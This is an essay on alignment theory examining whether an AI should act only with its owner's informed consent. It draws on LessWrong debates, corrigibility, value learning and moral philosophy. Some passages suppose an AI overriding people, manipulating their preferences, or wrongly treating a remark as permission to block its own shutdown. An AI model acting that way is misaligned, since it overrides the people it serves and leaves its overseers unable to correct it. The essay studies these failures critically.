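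An essay on LessWrong suggests why a capable AI might take the first option. Its author thinks that caring about others' welfare mainly suits dealings with those much less capable than you, such as animals and infants. Cooperation, which respects others' goals, suits dealings with those of similar ability, and deference suits dealings with trustworthy agents much more capable than you. An AI that followed this scheme might eventually treat people as people treat animals. The author says deference is unnatural for anyone much more capable than those around them, and sees this as one reason it is hard to build an AI that does what people intend.

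A commenter objected that animals have preferences too, and that we should try to follow them. Demski replied that a smart agent can get very different preferences out of a simpler agent by slightly changing the simpler agent's circumstances. The same problem makes the child's choice hard to respect in the babysitting example.

The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, asks why we should seek consent from people who can't fully govern their own lives and will probably choose badly. Someone with advancing dementia may forget the decision or not understand it. Being asked can help some patients regain or keep the ability to decide, but not those who will only get worse. Lillehammer answers that anyone capable of meaningful communication has an interest in being involved in decisions that mainly affect them, and that you can fail to respect this interest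 even while doing what is best for the person. He compares such a patient to a constitutional monarch who is still a child. Parliament shows respect by asking for the child's approval, although nobody expects a refusal.

In Lillehammer's account, other concerns can outweigh a refusal. A care robot might ask a man with dementia before washing him, come back later if he objected, and occasionally wash him anyway. This seems a humane way to look after him, but it gives consent a weaker role than Demski does. To justify overruling him, the robot would need a view of what is good for him, and Demski wanted to avoid relying on such views. Lillehammer also warns that asking can be manipulative, for instance when you know someone is too anxious to say no.

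In the diaper case, the parents' consent seems enough, just as adults make medical choices for infants. Demski doesn't discuss this solution. It wouldn't help with consequences that no human can understand, because nobody could give informed consent on everyone else's behalf.

One commenter on Demski's post offered a rule but explicitly declined to judge whether it was wise. Under this rule, you wait for consent if the animal or user would eventually give it, and help now if they never would. This gets the cat to the vet today. But because permanent refusal becomes a reason to go ahead, you should also kill a suffering golem at once if it would never agree to die, assuming that death would help it. A child who would appreciate dental treatment only as an adult has to wait until then to get it.

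Someone replied by asking about help that would be equally useful until shortly before the person would consent, and useless after that. Is there any benefit in waiting until the last useful moment, or is consent all or nothing? If it is all or nothing, getting closer to it achieves nothing in itself. Waiting could still be worthwhile if the helper is unsure when the person would consent, because they might do so earlier than expected.

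### Everyone else

Demski's robot has one owner, but he thought that an approach to alignment ultimately has to deal with all humans. He leaves this problem open. If the robot needed consent from everyone, it could hardly do anything. Even in a town of 10,000 people, each with an independent 99.9% chance of agreeing, the probability of unanimous consent would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000.

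Demski suggests that the robot might need consent only from the people an action affects. A low-impact action would require the agreement of those involved, and one that affected the whole future would perhaps require everyone's. The robot would then need a test of who is affected. If every effect counts, even the trip to buy bananas affects everyone. The robot could ignore effects that nobody can foresee, but it would still need a threshold for the rest. If its owner wants music at her garden party, the neighbours will hear it, and under a low threshold any one of them could veto the party. Raising the threshold would prevent this, but the robot could then impose small harms on a great many people without asking.

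The AI-written messages that Sharma and colleagues found raise the same problem. The senders had asked for the AI's help, but the partners and relatives who received the messages hadn't agreed to it.

Demski drew on libertarian ideas, but he doesn't propose requiring consent only from people whose rights an action would violate. Under that rule, a shopkeeper couldn't stop a robot from helping a rival open next door, but she could stop it from parking a van in her yard. Someone would have to give the robot a list of rights, and thousands of robots that respected those rights could still put every shopkeeper in town out of business.

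People usually settle questions of that size by voting or through institutions that balance different interests. Robots could act on the results, but the people who lost the vote wouldn't have consented. People who haven't been born can't vote or consent, and they have the most at stake in any action that affects the whole future.

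## Should autonomy be a constraint or one of the values an AI learns?

A robot that acts only on consent has to work out what people believe and want, as an ambitious value learner does. It could then also learn how much they value their autonomy, and weigh that against everything else they value. A commenter on Demski's post argued that this would be enough, because autonomy can be part of a utility function. An AI that had successfully learned someone's values would respect that person's autonomy if they valued it, and the commenter saw no reason to impose autonomy on someone who didn't.

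### Autonomy as a safeguard

Demski answered that one could say the same about corrigibility. A successful value learner would accept correction if people really wanted it to, but it makes sense to ensure corrigibility separately in case the value learning fails. He thinks respect for autonomy is useful in the same way. Because it requires people to understand what they are asking for, it helps prevent what he calls evil-genie failures, in which an AI grants a request in a way nobody wanted. It also makes it harder for an AI to satisfy people's preferences by manipulating them.

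The commenter thought that people want a corrigible AI because it will help them get other things, but that they probably want autonomy partly for its own sake. A value learner would therefore learn to respect autonomy but might not learn to be corrigible, since it would probably think it had a better way to give people what they ultimately want. The commenter then restated Demski's case to avoid this difficulty, arguing that even if autonomy is valuable in itself, designers can build in respect for it in case value learning doesn't work perfectly.

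Demski described consent as another way to apply the insights of value learning, one that leads to "something which is less of a ruthless maximizer at the end". Designers could instead take an ambitious value learner and add corrigibility, mild optimization, low impact and transparency. A consent rule might replace some of them or make them easier to add.

The commenter also wondered whether value learning itself violates autonomy. Someone might not want an AI to learn their values, and by the time the AI found this out, it would be too late. Demski partly agreed, but he was less worried about the loss of privacy than about AIs that optimize something reasonable-looking and get results nobody expected. He thought consent comes close to something fundamental about that danger, "though maybe not close enough", so he preferred to design consent in explicitly.

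He accepted that if designers get ambitious value learning really right, a system that won't trade autonomy off against other values is worse. But he denied that the rule imposes autonomy on people. They could eventually decide to run a value learner without any of these limits, and the rule would preserve their autonomy until then. Similarly, an owner who dislikes making decisions could tell her robot to run the household as it thinks best, provided she understood what that would involve.

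### When the insurance pays off

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI can gain 10 units of value for its owner by overriding her decision. It has learned to count her loss of autonomy as a loss of 6 units, so it expects a net gain of 4 and overrides her. But the true loss may be 15 units, in which case overriding her leaves her 5 units worse off.

| What the AI does | Result if the true cost is 6 | Result if the true cost is 15 |
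|---|---|---|
| Overrides her | +4 | −5 |
| Obeys a constraint against overriding | 0 | 0 |
| Asks her first, if she knows the true cost | +4 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the true cost is 15, the average result of overriding her is

4(1 − p) − 5p = 4 − 9p.

This is negative when p is greater than 4/9, or about 44%, and the constraint then does better. Designers who thought their AI had a 10% chance of being wrong would do better without the constraint. But the threshold falls quickly as the possible mistake gets worse. If the true harm in the bad case is 1,000, the average becomes 4 − 994p, and the constraint does better once p exceeds about 0.4%. Demski was mainly worried about large failures, so this version is closer to his argument.

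An AI that compares many plans is also more likely to act on a mistake. Suppose it has 100 ways to override its owner, each with a benefit of 10. It correctly estimates the harm of 99 of them at 6, but it estimates the harm of the last at 5 when the true figure is 15. The last plan looks best because of this error, so the AI chooses it and leaves her worse off by 5.

A better value learner could avoid some of these losses without a constraint. If the AI in the first example knew p, it could do the same calculation and leave its owner alone whenever p was above 4/9. It would also often have a reason to ask her. When p is 0.3, overriding her gives an average of 1.3 and asking gives 2.8, so the AI should ask unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain of 1.5.

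Shah (2019) argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that even a superintelligent AI needn't act in pursuit of a goal. In the comments, Shah distinguishes an AI that maximizes a known utility function from one that is uncertain about its utility function and learns it from people. The insurance argument applies most strongly to the first kind. It applies to the second only if the AI is wrong without knowing that it might be, because an AI with accurate doubts would already hold back when it should.

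An AI can be confidently wrong about what people want. Steven Byrnes asked in the same discussion how anyone could make sure that an AI has the goal of giving people what they want, instead of a similar goal that leads to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Shah thought this was a reasonable criticism. If the AI is wrong about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, it will learn some other goal, possibly a catastrophic one.

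Like Demski's robot, a value learner that counts autonomy among people's values has to distinguish people's own decisions from those that someone else has caused.

### Valuing autonomy and having a right to it

In *Autonomy Consequentialism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether you value autonomy over "utility". The second is whether people's rights over their own bodies are negative rights, which protect them from interference, or positive rights, which entitle them to help. If the rights are negative, we can also ask whether they matter in themselves or only because respecting them has good results.

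Chappell argues that valuing autonomy doesn't explain why negative rights should come first. Suppose a patient will die without a kidney transplant. Death would end all her choices, so someone who only wanted to maximize autonomy might take a kidney from an unwilling donor, who would lose much less autonomy. To rule this out, you have to give the donor's negative right priority, and Chappell thinks the only good justification for that is instrumental.

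Demski's reply to the commenter fits this view quite well. His robot respects a negative right, since it may not act without its owner's consent but has no duty to help an owner who never asks. Yet he defends the rule mainly by its results, as protection against evil genies and manipulation, so a consequentialist could have good reasons to build a non-consequentialist robot.

Others think that people's authority over their own lives doesn't depend on results. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen distinguishes a morality of humanity, which promotes others' welfare, from a morality of respect. The morality of respect constrains us out of recognition of rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. Many animals may be protected only by the morality of humanity, which would explain why it's acceptable to take a protesting cat to the vet but not a protesting adult.

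Basing the constraint on respect also changes the answer to the commenter's question about people who don't value autonomy. An owner who cares little about making her own decisions still has the authority to make them, and she can use it to hand them over. If designers ever build a value learner that makes no mistakes, they will no longer need the constraint as insurance, but they will still have a reason to keep it if it is based on respect.

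One could object that this is a dispute about words, because a utility function can describe any behaviour. A robot that maximizes a score will obey the rule if every possible history in which it acts without consent gets a low enough score. In the discussion of Shah's post, Adrià Garriga-Alonso points out that you can describe even a rock this way, as something that optimizes for keeping its molecules together and responding to forces according to the laws of physics, but finds such descriptions very unhelpful for most things.

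A designer who writes the robot's rule as a utility function still has to choose whose violations get the low score. They have to be the robot's own. If everyone's violations counted equally, the robot would act without consent once to stop two other robots from doing the same, which a constraint is supposed to prevent.

### How consent compares with corrigibility

Another commenter thought Demski's idea might work in practice for some of the same reasons as corrigibility. Human values are so complex that an AI has to be very capable to learn them well enough, and an AI that learns them badly can behave very badly. It seems easier to build an AI that is trying to help, even if it isn't very capable. Informed consent also seems easier to define or learn than everything people value. An AI that learned it reasonably well would probably behave well, though it would have to give up some good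 plans for lack of consent.

Treating autonomy as a constraint may not be much easier than learning values, because it is hard to infer what someone understands or to distinguish advice from manipulation. But a robot doesn't need to know all of its owner's values to learn that she hasn't agreed to sell her car. In most doubtful cases it can refrain from acting, whereas a value learner still has to estimate which outcome is best.

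To the commenter, consent also felt more like a limit placed on the AI, while corrigibility seemed to be part of the AI's motivation. A somewhat corrigible AI would want to become more corrigible, because the people it is helping would prefer that. A consent rule doesn't seem to have this advantage.

Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* uses the word in a very broad sense, for an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour, remain in control of his resources, and ensure that his AI systems keep doing all of this. An AI that wanted to help with these things would have a reason to look for faults in itself. By contrast, Demski's robot might notice that it often misunderstands its owner and still have no reason to fix the problem unless she asked it to.

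The robot would at least let her fix the problem, since it would need her consent to resist shutdown or modification. But the robot itself judges whether she has consented. Suppose she tells it not to let anything interrupt dinner. If it wrongly takes this as permission to stop her from switching it off, the same fault makes it both dangerous and harder to correct.

### Whether rules tolerate small mistakes

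Another commenter suggested that rules might be safer because they tolerate errors. Slight changes to a utility function tend to change an AI's behaviour a lot, which might not be true of slight changes to a rule. Researchers could then improve a rule-following AI by hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help.

Demski doubted it. He replied that hill climbing is itself a consequentialist procedure, so a slightly wrong direction still leads somewhere very wrong. He allowed that Christiano's approach to training might be an exception, because its steps don't apply more and more optimization to a function fixed in advance. The commenter answered that people would do the climbing by proposing a design, estimating how well aligned it is and adjusting it. This makes the suggestion more plausible, but it still depends on whether people can tell if each change is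 an improvement.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers some support for the commenter. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for great pessimism about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It accepts that even minor flaws may be a problem in an AI that optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals, but argues that people can benefit from safe AI without building one like that. If that is right, a slightly faulty rule may be tolerable in a robot that isn't trying to reshape the future.

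An AI with a constraint may still have other goals, though, and its search for good plans can find gaps in the constraint. Suppose a robot compares 100 ways to reduce its owner's bills and wrongly believes that she has consented to one of them. If that plan saves the most money, the robot will choose it, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. The same problem arises when an AI misjudges how bad it is to violate someone's autonomy. Demski's requirement that plans stay within the owner's expectations would help, and the robot could also check whether a new plan violates the spirit of the rule.

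Uncertainty makes it hard to treat any constraint as absolute. If a robot acts whenever it is 99.9% sure of consent, and its errors are independent, the chance that it acts without consent at least once in 1,000 such actions is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63.

Demski's higher threshold for important actions should make serious violations rarer. But to apply it, the robot needs some idea of how good or bad an action's results would be, so the constraint depends partly on learned values, including any mistakes in them.

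Many moral philosophers who believe in constraints think it is permissible to break them when enough is at stake. This exception would rarely matter for a household robot. An AI that affects millions of people might face stakes that high every day, and so regularly override people while following its moral theory correctly. A constraint with no exceptions would prevent this, but it would also stop the AI from overriding anyone to prevent a disaster.

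A constraint is also harder to pass on than a value. An AI that wants to save as many lives as possible has a reason to build successors that want the same, because they will save lives too. A robot that refuses to act without consent doesn't automatically have a reason to give its successors the same rule, since the rule is about its own actions. It might also have no reason to keep the rule if it rewrote its own code. Designers would need to add something that makes the robot preserve the rule.

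Demski's rule already helps with this. Building a successor is an action, so the robot would need its owner's informed consent, and it would have to tell her if the new robot wouldn't ask before acting. Whether this protects her depends on how carefully she considers the request. People can pursue ambitious goals and work to improve themselves while still caring about norms, which also gives some reason for optimism, but they can't redesign their own minds as freely as an AI might.

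### Problems shared with other approaches

The commenter who began the exchange ended by saying that Demski's idea seems to share several problems with other approaches that don't rely on goal-directed AI. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, had described three such problems in the comments on Shah's post, published four days before Demski's.

Researchers have theory about goal-directed agents that they may one day be able to use to reason rigorously about which ones are safe. Dai didn't know whether a comparable theory of corrigibility was possible. Shah thought a decent solution without a formal theory would very likely be good enough, and that there wasn't time for a more formal one. Dai replied that theory also helps people think clearly when they reason informally, and that corrigible agents were confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed and considered this the biggest drawback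 of trying to build AI without goals. Demski's sketch has this drawback too, since he wasn't sure how human expectations would limit the robot's plans.

Dai also worried that competition may push designers back toward something close to a goal-directed agent, because such agents are efficient by nature, while the designers of an alternative have to make it both efficient and safe. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and he hoped to convince everyone involved of the danger. A robot that waits for consent could easily face this competitive pressure, because customers can see the delays every day but may never see the accidents that the delays prevent.

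Dai also worried that most alternatives keep humans involved in decisions and so inherit human weaknesses, such as untrustworthiness, trouble cooperating, and values that drift or that others can corrupt. Shah objected that an AI's goal also has to come from humans. Dai suggested that it could come from idealized humans, meaning people as they would be under much better conditions for thinking. Shah asked why real humans couldn't defer to the idealized ones if they thought that was better.

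Dai replied that something might corrupt the real humans before this became possible. An AI whose final goal was to defer to idealized humans could still recover, because it would start deferring to them once it was powerful enough to work out what they would want. Shah agreed that this might solve the problem and that it was unclear whether an AI without goals could do something similar. Dai still considered the two approaches about equally unpromising overall, while Shah was more hopeful about AI without goals.

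Demski's rule lets people hand their decisions to such an AI later. But if others had already manipulated them into wanting something different, his robot would have to wait for consent that they might never give.
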